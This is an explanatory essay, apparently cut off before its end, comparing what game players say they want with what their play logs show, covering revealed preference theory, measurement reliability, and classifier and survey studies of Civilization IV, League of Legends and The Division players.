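# What players say they want and what their play shows: inferring human preferences from behaviour in games

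## Two ways of finding out what a player wants

People play games for different reasons, and designers, psychologists and economists all have reason to find out what a particular player wants. They can ask her, or they can infer her goal from how she plays. The two methods often give different answers.

Suppose a questionnaire asks a player, Ines, why she plays a large fantasy game, and she ticks "to explore the world". The log of her next session shows that she spent two and a half of its three hours fighting. She may misjudge herself, but there are other possible explanations. Perhaps the game keeps the gates to new regions shut until a player has beaten enough enemies, in which case a keen explorer would also fight for hours. Perhaps the gates were open, but she lacked the skill to survive beyond them and every attempt to explore ended in a fight near the entrance. She may have wrongly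 believed that one of the captains she fought was carrying a map. Or she could have changed her mind between answering on Monday and playing on Thursday.

The log looks the same in all five cases, but Ines's answer is false only if she misjudges herself. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses an example similar to the mistake about the captain, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next.

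A *self-report* is a person's own answer, usually on a questionnaire, about what she wants or how she acts. An *inferred preference* is one that a researcher estimates from her actions by a stated method. The method matters because a game log contains only actions, so the researcher needs an assumption to conclude that a player who fought wanted to fight.

### Why economists turned to choices

Economists call an inferred preference a *revealed preference*, an idea that goes back to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson. Economists of the late nineteenth century had explained purchases by utility, which many of them understood as an amount of pleasure. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) describes how economists abandoned this view of utility. Critics objected that nobody can observe another person's feelings, and by the early twentieth century introspection,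 which the empiricist John Stuart Mill had defended in economics, no longer counted as scientific observation. By the 1930s the leading theorists had given up amounts of utility and assumed only that a consumer can rank bundles of goods as better, worse or equal.

Samuelson thought this repair incomplete. He argued that once utility was no longer treated as a psychological quantity, it could explain behaviour only circularly. A consumer bought something because it had more utility for her, and the evidence of its utility was that she bought it. The rankings were open to the same objection. If economists cannot learn from introspection how much utility a good yields, they also cannot learn from it the rate at which a consumer would swap one good for another and feel no worse off. Samuelson found "vestigial traces" of utility in even the newest theory, and proposed to start from what people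 choose.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that a consumer who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought. Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If her choices have revealed that she prefers bundle A to bundle B, they should not reveal on another occasion that she prefers B to A.

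A shop in Ines's game illustrates the test. On Monday a map costs 1 coin and an arrow costs 2. Ines buys 4 maps and 3 arrows for 10 coins. She could have bought 5 maps and 2 arrows for 9, so by Samuelson's principle she prefers the bundle she chose. On Tuesday the shop swaps the two prices, and she buys 5 maps and 2 arrows for 12 coins, although Monday's bundle would have cost only 11. Her purchases break the axiom, and no fixed ranking in which more is better can account for both days. The test detects this inconsistency but can't identify its cause, which may be that she changed her mind overnight or bought carelessly.

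Later economists used the method to construct utility functions, which are rules that give each bundle a number. In 1967 Sydney Afriat studied finite lists of purchases that pass a related test, one that also rules out contradictions across a chain of several choices. He proved that for any such list there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best the consumer could afford. Beck notes the irony that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying tools for computing it. Economists now use these functions to predict choices they have not observed. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods from computer science, likewise estimates from behaviour how much an agent wants each outcome.

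The standard argument for starting from choices is that researchers can directly observe choices but not preferences. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, quotes a widely used graduate textbook that recommends the approach for this reason. Scholars disagree about how far Samuelson himself distrusted inner states. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, uses Samuelson's work from his Harvard years to argue that the familiar picture of him as a young man determined to rid economics of utility is misleading, and that from about mid-1938 he favoured a theory built on rankings.

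Some economists go beyond the argument about evidence and hold that a preference is simply a pattern in a person's choices. On that view, Ines prefers fighting, and her questionnaire answer concerns something else, so it doesn't conflict with her play. Beck argues against this view on the grounds that what a person chooses depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi may like wasabi or hate it. If that is right, an inferred preference is an estimate that can be wrong. Beck also sets out the case for admitting other evidence about what people want and believe, including what they say.

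### What games add

Grocery shopping, the usual example in this literature, is poorly suited to comparing what people say with what they do, because the economist sees the receipt but rarely knows what else the shopper noticed on the shelf. Games are better in this respect, and a research field already studies them partly with this comparison in mind. *Player modelling* means building a description of a player's skills, habits or goals from data about her play. Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues (2013), in *Player Modeling*, distinguish it from player profiling, which sorts people by facts that stay fixed while they play, such as age or personality. Other researchers use "profiling" more narrowly. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) quotes a definition of it as the search for correlations between what a player does in a game and her scores on a personality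 test.

Researchers can infer what players want from *telemetry*, the automatic log a game keeps of what each player did. *Active Player Modelling* (2013) describes applying learning algorithms to these logs, sometimes from huge numbers of players. The simplest models predict one in-game behaviour from another, while more ambitious ones try to predict the player's experience. In work from 2010, Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius collected data from hundreds of people playing a clone of *Super Mario Bros*, including how long each spent running and how often each jumped. With a model that predicts experience from such features, a designer can hold a player's habits constant and search for the level that player should like best.

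A game has written rules as well as a log, and a researcher who knows the rules can often list the *choice set*, meaning the actions open to a person at the moment of choosing, including those she did not take. In chess the list is complete. In Ines's case, the researcher can check whether the gates were open and can see from her earlier attempts whether she could survive beyond them. These checks either rule out two of the five explanations or confirm one. The researcher can't check in the same way what Ines believed about the captain, or whether she changed her mind between the questionnaire and the session.

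The advantage shrinks as games grow. Yannakakis and colleagues point out that some players choose among hundreds of possibilities several times a second. No one can weigh that many options so quickly, so a list of everything the rules allowed overstates what the player considered. The log also depends on its designers' decisions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, note that one entry may stand for a button press, a meaningful act such as buying an item, or a total over a whole session, and that this determines whether a model learns motor habits, strategic routines or overall levels of activity.

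Predicting a player's actions is also not the same as knowing her preferences. Luo and colleagues report on Maia4All, a chess model that adapts to one person from as few as 800 positions, roughly 20 games. It then predicts about 53.2% of that person's moves in positions it has not seen, compared with 51.4% for an earlier model that accounts for skill but not for the individual. No part of the model has to correspond to a goal or a named trait. It could be picking up a fondness for attack, a gap in the player's opening knowledge, or both. To test whether a model has found a preference, researchers need to check its estimate against a known correct answer, or *ground truth*, and a list of moves does not supply one.

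### Four things a question may ask about

The obvious candidate for that ground truth is the player's own answer, but "Do you play to explore?" is several questions at once.

The question may be about a lasting trait, such as what Ines tends to want across months of play. One session is weak evidence of that. Luo and colleagues similarly observe that an action repeated within one encounter in a log need not indicate the same preference as that action repeated over several days. The traits a person has in life may also not show in their play. Yannakakis and colleagues cite work in which van Lankveld and others had some success inferring players' personalities from their behaviour in a game, but found that an introverted person may well play in a way that looks extroverted.

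The researcher may instead ask Ines about her goal for this session. Her answer and the log then cover the same three hours, so he can learn more from a disagreement between them, provided he asks close to the time of play. Ines can still set out to explore and fail, so her goal may differ from the outcome.

Whether she enjoys the result is a separate matter, since she may seek a fight, get one, and find it tedious. Actions are a poor guide to enjoyment. Yannakakis and colleagues observe that a player who hardly touches the controls may be thoughtful and captivated, or bored and busy with something else. Companies often track whether players come back, but Luo and colleagues caution that this does not measure enjoyment directly. Questionnaires measure enjoyment more easily, though their format affects the result. A researcher can ask the player to give a rating, pick a label such as "frustrating",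 or say which of two levels she liked better. Yannakakis and colleagues cite a comparison in which ratings were less consistent than rankings and more affected by the order in which people had played the levels.

Finally, Ines may be describing the preference she would like to have. She might admire players who wander off to look at ruins and wish she were one of them. Her hours of fighting do not refute that wish, but the questionnaire records her answer in the same way as answers from players who already prefer exploring.

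A study can therefore find a gap between players' answers and their actions when neither is wrong, because the answers may be about one of these things and the actions about another. Luo and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Green and others in which features of play predicted how well a player matched computer-generated play styles, but not which style players said they had. This could mean that players know themselves poorly, but it could equally mean that they understood "my style" differently from the people who designed the computed styles.

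### How noise hides agreement

Most studies compare answers with actions across many people and express the result as a *correlation*, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. If the time players spend exploring rises in a straight line with the interest they report in it, *r* is +1. If there is no straight-line relationship between the two, *r* is 0. A correlation measures how players compare with each other, not whether their answers are accurate. If every player claimed exactly twice the hours they spend exploring, *r* would be +1 even though every answer was wrong.

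Correlations between questionnaires and behaviour are often small. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which questionnaires about self-control and laboratory tasks thought to draw on it correlated at only 0.10 on average. One possible cause is that at least one of the measures is noisy. *Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when researchers repeat it on the same person, from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect repetition).

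Behavioural tasks tend to give less repeatable results than questionnaires. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes this difference between risk-taking tasks and personality questionnaires in research on about 1,500 people. Part of the reason is that a questionnaire asks how a person typically behaves, as *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* explains, while a task measures a single performance on a single day. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that experimenters designed many of these tasks to produce a strong effect in everyone, and a task can't distinguish people well if they all behave alike on it.

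Noise in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero, by an amount that a simple formula gives:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between the wish to explore and the tendency to explore is 0.6. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and a single logged session has a reliability of 0.4. The researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.34, which is 0.6 multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (about 0.57). Even if wish and tendency correlated perfectly, she could expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.57.

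More data on each player makes the measurement more reliable. If a researcher averages *k* comparable sessions, each with reliability *ρ*, the average has a reliability of *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). Averaging four sessions that each have a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of about 0.73. This raises the observed correlation in the example from 0.34 to about 0.46, although nothing about the players has changed.

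Researchers also reverse the shrinkage formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904. It can show that noise alone doesn't explain a low correlation. If the self-control measures behind that average of 0.10 had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the corrected figure would be only 0.18. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the same check to language models, comparing their questionnaire answers with ratings of their behaviour. After correction, the correlations for four of the five traits measured remained between −0.18 and +0.26.

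The correction needs good estimates of both reliabilities, and when one is close to zero, the division can turn a chance result into a large number. It also assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. If a player rates herself an explorer every time because she would like to be one, her answer is highly reliable, so the formula makes almost no correction for it.

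## The Civilization IV study: classifiers against players' own labels

Researchers can also infer people's preferences with a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. In many strategy games, the designers wrote the preferences of computer-controlled players into the game's files as numbers. Researchers can train a classifier on matches between these players, then apply it to matches that people play. Marlos Machado tried this in his 2013 thesis, *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning*, and compared the classifiers' labels with what seven people said about their own play.

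He used *Civilization IV*, a strategy game in which each player runs a civilisation for up to 460 turns, founding cities, raising armies, paying for research and bargaining with rivals. A player can win through conquest, science or culture, so two people may want different things from the same match.

### Preferences in the game's files

A leader named after a historical ruler heads each computer-controlled civilisation. The designers gave the leaders preferences, which they called "flavors", for things such as culture, gold, growth, military, religion and science. Each leader has either one flavor set to 10, or one set to 5 and another to 2. The rest are 0.

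A fan forum user explained how these numbers work in reply to Slobadog's question, *What does &lt;Flavors&gt; mean?* When a leader decides what to build or research, the game multiplies the leader's flavor value by the matching value on each available item and adds the result to that item's score. If a theatre has a culture value of 3, its score rises by 15 for a leader whose culture flavor is 5. A leader whose culture flavor is 0 adds nothing to the score but may still build the theatre for other reasons. A flavor is therefore an *attribute weight*, meaning how much one feature of an option counts in a choice.

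The weight can be a poor description of how the leader plays. Spronck and den Teuling (2010), in *Player Modeling in Civilization IV*, discuss Tokugawa, who has a science value of 5 but tends to do badly at science because he refuses to make deals with other players. They point out that he would fall far behind without the high value. Someone watching him play would be unlikely to guess that the value is so high.

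### The 2010 experiment

Machado built on work by Spronck and den Teuling, who had six leaders fight duels on a tiny map. Each pair met eight times, and the researchers recorded the game state at the end of every turn. They dropped the first 100 turns of each match, which go much the same way whoever is playing, which left almost 55,000 observations. Each observation contained 25 basic facts, such as the number of cities, wealth and military power, along with more than 100 comparisons with the opponent or with earlier turns. They trained one classifier for each of the six flavors and another for aggression.

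A classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret without the *majority-class baseline*, the accuracy a program would get by ignoring the play and always guessing the most common answer. In the first set of test matches, the correct value for culture was 0 in 11,828 of 17,939 observations, so a program that always answered "0" would be right 65.9% of the time.

The first test used new matches between the same six leaders. The classifiers did substantially better than the baseline on aggression, culture, gold, military and religion, and slightly better on growth and science. Spronck and den Teuling then tried six leaders that the classifiers had not been trained on, and the predictions were worse than the baseline for every preference.

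A program can do well on players in its training data by recognising who they are. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with four imaginary people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the program trains on some of each person's records and is tested on the rest, it scores 100%, because it has learned that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy. On new people, it is right about half the time. The same problem appeared in real phone-sensor data from two people. A program that recognised activities such as sitting and climbing stairs had an error rate of 2% when both people's records were in the training data and 27% when it was tested on someone new. *Estimating blood pressure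 from the electrocardiogram* describes how the same problem inflates accuracy in attempts to predict blood pressure from heart recordings.

The choice of leaders made this problem worse in the *Civilization IV* experiment. All six training leaders had either a military flavor or a religion flavor, and none had both. "Prefers religion" and "has no military preference" therefore described the same leaders, so a classifier could not learn the difference from the labels. Three of the six new leaders did not fit this pattern, since Saladin had both flavors and Peter and Victoria had neither. Growth and science each belonged to only one training leader. Tokugawa was the only one with the science flavor, so a classifier for science was in effect trained to recognize him.

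Even leaders with identical flavors can play differently. Cyrus and Washington both have 5 for military, 2 for growth and 0 for everything else, and differ by one point in aggression. Spronck and den Teuling trained another classifier to identify which of the original six leaders a player most resembled. Cyrus resembled Napoleon, an aggressive military leader, but the classifier labelled Washington as Mansa Musa, who is peaceful and interested in gold. Spronck and den Teuling explained that special-purpose code determines how leaders play more than the flavors do. They concluded that a model of such a complex game should be designed to recognise play styles instead of exact preference values.

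Two people also took part, a novice who played two matches and a fairly experienced player who played four. Both wrote comments on what they were trying to do, and the researchers turned these comments into preference values. For the novice, the classifiers did worse than the baseline on every preference. For the experienced player, the classifiers were right about culture 92% of the time, compared with 51% for the baseline, and about gold 81% of the time, compared with 56%. On growth, military and religion, they roughly matched the baseline.

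The researchers had asked the experienced player to keep to one focus throughout each match, as a computer leader would. That instruction alone could have produced the result, so the result may not mean that experienced players have clearer preferences or describe them better. The comparison also includes only one experienced player and one less experienced player. Spronck and den Teuling call the human results hard to interpret, because they had assigned the preference values themselves.

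### Machado's seven players

Machado removed that step by having the players label their own matches. Each of the seven played one match and then said which of the six preferences had guided their play. He treated each preference as a separate yes-or-no question and trained several kinds of classifier on matches between computer leaders. He then ran them on the human matches, which totalled 1,825 turns.

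He reported accuracies above 60% for most of the preferences, but religion was the only one on which any classifier beat the majority-class baseline of always giving the more common answer.

| Whose play | Preference | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced player, Spronck and den Teuling | Culture | 92% | 51% |
| Experienced player, Spronck and den Teuling | Gold | 81% | 56% |
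| Seven players, Machado | Religion, best result | 60.7% | 53.5% |
| Seven players, Machado | Religion, next best | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Seven players, Machado | Culture | 94.5% | at least 94.5% |

The figure for culture is the highest in the table, but it is not evidence that the classifier learned anything. Nearly all the turns came from players who had given the same answer about culture, so a program that repeated that answer every time would have scored at least as well.

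A classifier can be less accurate than the baseline and still have learned something. If 5 of 100 turns belong to a player who wants culture, a classifier that finds 4 of them and raises 6 false alarms among the other 95 is right on 93 turns. Always answering "no" is right on 95 but finds none of the 5. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a researcher has to count hits and false alarms separately.

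The result for religion is weaker than it looks, because the 1,825 turns came from only seven people and each player's turns are not independent. A player who has built many temples by turn 200 still has them on turn 201, and her label stays the same for the whole match. If the classifier misclassifies her on one turn, it will probably do so on later turns too. The best religion classifier was right on about 131 more turns than the baseline. Players contributed about 261 turns each on average, so half of one player's match could account for the whole difference.

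A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each person contributes *m* turns, and *r* is the correlation between turns of the same match in whether the classifier is right, then *n* turns carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* were 0, all 1,825 turns would count, and chance would typically move the accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A lead of 7.2 points would then be very strong evidence. With *r* at only 0.1, the turns are worth about 68 independent cases, and chance typically moves the accuracy by about 6 points. If the classifier were always right or always wrong about a given person, *r* would be 1 and there would be seven cases, one for each player. Machado also tested six preferences with several classifiers, which gave luck more than one opportunity to produce a winner.

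Machado then checked whether the classifiers agreed better with experienced and confident players, as den Teuling's results had suggested they would. Their agreement was not consistently better. This is a reason to distrust the earlier contrast between the novice and the veteran, but not a strong one, because dividing seven people leaves very small groups.

### Why a player and a classifier might disagree

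Suppose Ines had been one of the seven. She says that she played for religion, and the classifier's verdict is that she did not.

She may be wrong. She answered after a match of several hundred turns, and might remember the excitement of founding a religion better than the long stretches of building banks. Knowing how the match ended could also affect her answer. If she finished with a full treasury, she may decide that she had wanted gold all along.

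Or Ines and the designers may mean different things by "religion". In the game's files, a religion preference is extra weight on the items the designers marked as religious. Ines may mean that she spread her faith to stay on good terms with her neighbours. Another player might build just as many temples for the culture they added to her cities, and say she played for culture. Both women would be describing their goals correctly.

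Third, the classifier may have learned from players too unlike Ines. A computer leader's flavor values never change during a match, whereas Ines may turn to religion on turn 150 and give it up when a neighbour attacks. She may also lack the skill to get what she wants. Wealth and number of cities measure how a player is doing, so a beginner who cares about gold but runs out of it will look like someone who never cared.

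Finally, Ines may have named a preference she would like to have rather than the one she showed in her play. A more accurate classifier would not settle which of the two a designer should serve, because that depends on whose goal counts.

All four explanations would produce the same result in Machado's data, a "yes" from the player and a "no" from the classifier. Recruiting 700 players instead of seven would have measured the rate of disagreement far more precisely, but would not have shown its cause. He could have asked players to label the same match again a week later to see how stable their answers were, though a stable answer can still be wrong. He could also have given half of them the designers' definitions before they answered, to see how much depended on the meaning of the words. If he had assigned people a goal and the classifiers had failed to find it, faulty self-knowledge could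 hardly have been the reason. Spronck and den Teuling came close to this when they asked their experienced player to keep to one focus, but they still had to work out the labels from written comments.

Their other results give some reason to suspect the classifiers first. In tests on unfamiliar computer leaders, the classifiers did worse than the baseline on every preference, even though the correct values came from the game's files and didn't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation. A method that can't find a preference in a new computer player may well miss it in a person, even one who knows her own preferences well. Machado used different classifiers and a different description of play, so the comparison is only suggestive.

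### Checking a method against imperfect labels

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a wrong label can distort a test of this kind. Suppose an inference method gives the right answer with probability *p*, and a player's label is right with probability *q*. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, the probability that they agree is

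*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If a method is right 90% of the time and the labels are right 80% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they agree in 74%. A researcher who treats the labels as ground truth will report 74% accuracy for a method whose real accuracy is 90%. Even a perfect method would score only 80%, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

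The formula can also be rearranged to estimate a method's own accuracy. If the method agrees with the labels in a proportion *a* of cases, its accuracy is (*a* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1). For Machado's best figure for religion, 60.7%, the result is very different depending on how accurate one assumes the players' labels are.

| If the players' labels are right | the classifier is right |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 60.7% of the time |
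| 90% | 63% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 60.7% | 100% |

A poor classifier checked against accurate players can get the same score as a perfect classifier checked against players who are often wrong about themselves. If the labels were right only half the time, every method would score 50%, however accurate it was. Machado had no independent estimate of *q*, so his data can't show which row of the table applies. The same uncertainty affects the newer method of inferring goals by having language models read play records, if researchers check the results against players' own labels.

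Training a classifier directly on people's matches and labels would avoid the differences between people and computer leaders, but the classifier would also learn from the wrong labels. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* notes that standard classifier theory assumes the labels contain no errors, and shows that random errors pull the apparent odds towards even. If one label in five is wrong, a player whose true odds of wanting culture are 9 to 1 will appear to have odds of about 2.8 to 1.

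These calculations assume that the two sets of errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines independence exactly. Among cases with the same true answer, a labeller's score on each case is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus its accuracy on those cases. The errors are independent in the sample if the product of the two labellers' scores averages zero for every true answer.

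Dependence can raise or lower the score. Suppose that each labeller is equally accurate whatever the true answer is, and let *e* be the average product over all cases. The probability of agreement is then 2*e* higher than it would be under independence. Suppose also that the method that is right 90% of the time errs only where the labels, which are right 80% of the time, are wrong too. This could happen if both the classifier and the players themselves judge by the number of temples, and so misjudge people who built many for another reason or who wanted religion but built few. Then *e* is 0.08 and the two agree in 90% of cases. The flawed method scores higher than a perfect one, which would get 80%, because it repeats half of the labels' mistakes. If the method instead errs only where the labels are right, agreement drops to 70%.

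A second labeller can help find bad labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) uses one for a model that reads a message and chooses among options. A second model from a different family, which saw only the message and the options, agreed with the original label on 1,028 of 1,065 items. When the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched either labeller, the tested model's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.0%. For *Civilization IV*, the second labeller might be an experienced player watching a recording of the match, although she would have to guess the goal from the play, just as the classifier does.

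The disagreements in the 2026 experiment did not look random. On 33 contested choice questions, the second labeller picked the option most easily confused with the original one in 11 or 16 cases, depending on how the researchers determined which options were easily confused. The researchers also estimated that random mistakes in 3.5% of the training labels would lower the model's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while the same number of swaps between easily confused options would lower it by about 1.3. Players who say "culture" when the designers would say "religion" would be making the second kind of mistake, which reduces accuracy more.

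## Surveys matched to game logs

Several research teams have surveyed players of commercial games and compared their answers with their game logs. Unlike Machado, they did not have to train a classifier on computer-controlled players first, and most of them studied hundreds or thousands of people instead of seven. Their results look contradictory. In one game, players' motives were almost unrelated to their match statistics, while in another, a model could usually predict from the logs which of two players had reported feeling more competent.

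### Small correlations in League of Legends

In *League of Legends*, two teams try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a champion. Brühlmann, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Motivational Profiling of League of Legends Players*, surveyed 750 people recruited through the game's Reddit forum. Eighteen of the questions, drawn from self-determination theory, asked why they played. The theory ranks motives by how freely a person acts. Intrinsic motivation, or playing because it is enjoyable, is at one end, and amotivation, a lack of any real motive, is at the other. Four kinds of extrinsic motivation fall between them, including playing to avoid guilt and playing because the game seems personally important.

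The researchers then downloaded about a year and a half of the players' match histories, which covered nearly a million matches on the game's main map. They used these to calculate 26 statistics for each player, such as time played, win rate, kills, gold earned and assists (helping a teammate to kill an opponent).

They listed only correlations of at least 0.10 in either direction, and the largest was 0.15, between considering the game important and having reached a high level. Players with more intrinsic motivation had slightly more assists in ranked matches (0.11), and amotivated players had slightly fewer (−0.11). Even in the largest correlation, one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other (0.15 squared).

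These links are probably not all due to chance. Six motives and 26 statistics give 156 correlations. If motives and play were unrelated, about one would reach 0.10 in a sample of this size, but 27 did. Noise in the questionnaire does not explain why the correlations are so small. The scale for personal importance had a reliability of 0.70, and correcting for that raises the correlation of 0.15 only to 0.18.

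The choice of statistics may matter more. The game matches teams of similar ability, so most players win about half the time whatever their motives. The other statistics mostly describe how a match went, which also depends on the nine other players.

Brühlmann and colleagues also sorted the players into four groups by their combination of motives. On a seven-point scale, the "Intrinsic" group rated its enjoyment at 6.07 on average, and the "Amotivated" group at 5.01. Yet the Intrinsic group had played an average of 1,560 matches and the Amotivated group 1,510, and both had won 51% of their ranked matches. An analyst who saw only the match counts and win rates would have had no reason to suspect that one group was enjoying the game less.

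Other researchers have asked about motives that correspond more closely to things players can choose to do. In *Online gaming motivations scale*, Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson (2012) used answers from 2,072 people in the United States and 645 in Hong Kong and Taiwan to develop a scale with three broad motives (achievement, social contact and immersion), and compared it with in-game behaviour. Brühlmann and colleagues report that in *World of Warcraft*, a large online fantasy game, players with a strong achievement motive were more likely to enter dungeons and fight other players. Overall, though, behaviour predicted motives only "to some extent".

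A broad motive can also hide differences that would show up in play. *Motivations for Play in Online Games* (Yee, 2006), which used an earlier version of the scale, divided achievement into advancement, interest in the game's mechanics, and competition. Two players with the same achievement score could therefore play very differently, one calculating the best equipment and the other duelling.

Brühlmann and colleagues also describe a study in which Kahn and others surveyed more than 18,000 *League of Legends* players. People who said they played to socialise had more teammates they already knew, those who liked to complete things had tried more champions, and competitive players had more kills.

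Schaekermann and others compared the logs of people who played *Destiny*, an online shooting game, with their survey answers about curiosity. Players with more social curiosity, an interest in other people, tended to explore more. An analyst who saw only the logs might easily mistake this interest in people for an interest in places.

### How the models for The Division reached 80%

In *Your Gameplay Says It All*, Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019) tried to predict players' questionnaire answers from their logs in *Tom Clancy's The Division*, an online shooting game. Some of the researchers worked at the studio that made the game. The team started with 443 players and kept 298 after removing incomplete, corrupted and extreme records.

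The players answered 24 questions about four experiences: competence (a sense of mastery), autonomy (a sense of control over one's actions), relatedness (a sense of connection with others) and presence (a feeling of being inside the game's world). Most of the 30 features taken from the logs were totals, such as days played, missions completed and hours spent in groups, and four recorded which of four play styles a player belonged to.

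Given two players, the models predicted which one had reported more competence, for example, rather than predicting each player's score. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. The researchers split the players into ten groups, trained a model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

The paper's abstract gives accuracies of 92% to 94%, but those come from the test groups on which the models did best. The best type of model averaged 79.9%. Each test group contained only about 30 people, so the results would vary a good deal by chance. If they had a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the best of ten would typically be about 94%. Brühlmann and colleagues cite lower averages for the study, 65.9% for the simpler, linear models and 75.6% for the nonlinear ones.

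Even 80% looks hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.1. For two measures that follow a joint bell curve, a standard formula converts a correlation into the share of pairs that it puts in the right order:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

A correlation of 0.1 orders 53% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. Ordering 80% correctly would require a correlation of 0.81.

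Part of the difference comes from leaving out the pairs that are hardest to order. Melhart and colleagues ignored pairs of players whose scores differed by less than 10%, because so small a gap might be noise. For example, they would drop a pair with scores of 4.0 and 4.2 but keep one with 4.0 and 4.6. Judging by the number of comparisons they report, they kept about 55% of pairs for autonomy and 79% for relatedness. If a researcher drops the closest third of pairs, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough for 80% accuracy. But with a correlation of 0.1, only about 54% of the remaining pairs would be ordered correctly, so leaving out close pairs can't be the main reason for the difference.

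The number of features makes a bigger difference. The *League of Legends* correlations compare one motive with one statistic at a time, whereas the models for *The Division* combined up to 30 features. Suppose that 30 features each correlate at 0.1 with the answer and not at all with each other. Their best combination would correlate at √(30 × 0.1²), or about 0.55. It would order 68% of all pairs correctly, and about 75% after excluding the third of pairs with the closest answers.

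| Link between log and answer | All pairs | Without the closest third |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, *r* = 0.1 | 53% | 54% |
| Thirty unrelated features, each *r* = 0.1 | 68% | 75% |
| Correlation needed for 80% accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Someone who plays on more days usually also completes more missions, so the real features overlap, and weak links alone would not add up to this much. But a nonlinear model can use combinations of features. Long hours may mean one thing for a player who advanced steadily and another for one who rushed to the highest level. With the 26 features other than play style, nonlinear models averaged 79.3% and linear ones 74.3%. Brühlmann and colleagues note that individual features correlated weakly with answers in *The Division* too. They did not combine their own 26 statistics in this way, so *League of Legends* logs may also contain more information about motives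 than the separate correlations suggest.

The two teams also asked different questions, one about why people play *League of Legends* and the other about how far *The Division* satisfies certain needs. A player who has finished most of the missions has good reason to say she feels competent, whatever made her start. The logs from *The Division* also recorded more of what players chose to do, such as whether they played alone, joined groups or entered the Dark Zone, where players can rob each other.

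The logs ran from 2016 to 2018, and the players answered the questionnaire in 2018, so their experiences in the game could have shaped their answers. The models may have detected the effects of playing rather than the reasons for it.

The average of 80% may be somewhat too high. Each model trained on roughly 40,000 to 56,000 comparisons, but these came from only about 268 people and, like the turns in Machado's matches, were not independent. The researchers also tried 25 settings for the nonlinear models and do not describe a separate group of players for choosing among them. Choosing without one tends to inflate the measured accuracy of the best setting.

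Melhart and colleagues argue that ranking players removes biases in how people answer. Ranking avoids assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but a player who gives high marks to everything will still rank above others who felt the same and answered more cautiously. They suggest that future work compare each player's answers with her own usual level, which would correct for this.

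### Doubts about the questionnaires

Unreliable questionnaires could also explain weak links between answers and logs. For the doctoral thesis *Understanding Specific Gaming Experiences*, Hughes (2023) gave 1,683 players 177 questions from 11 questionnaires about why people play. The questions made up 45 scales. Hughes estimated each scale's reliability from how well the answers to its questions agreed with one another. Only 27 scales reached 0.70, the thesis's threshold for moderate reliability, and the lowest was 0.45.

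Hughes then looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer alike, whichever questionnaire they came from, and found 19. The groups often did not match the names of the scales. Three scales were called "Challenge", but only one had any questions in the group about enjoying difficult games. Questions about escapism split into two groups, one about getting away from problems and the other about experiencing something new. No question from a scale called "Autonomy/Exploration" was in the group about exploring.

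Scores on that last scale might therefore correlate only weakly with the hours players spent exploring, even if the players answered accurately.

Hughes reworded 49 questions and put all of them on the same seven-point scale, so the figures do not apply exactly to the original questionnaires. The figures may still be a fair guide to the questionnaires as researchers use them, since researchers reported rewording questions in 39% of the papers Hughes checked.

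### What players remember

Researchers can check how long someone played against game logs, but they have no similar record of motives. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) asked people how many hours they had spent on a game in the past two weeks and compared the answers with logs from the game's publisher. They had both figures for 469 players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, a cartoon shooting game, and 2,714 players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, in which players look after an island village.

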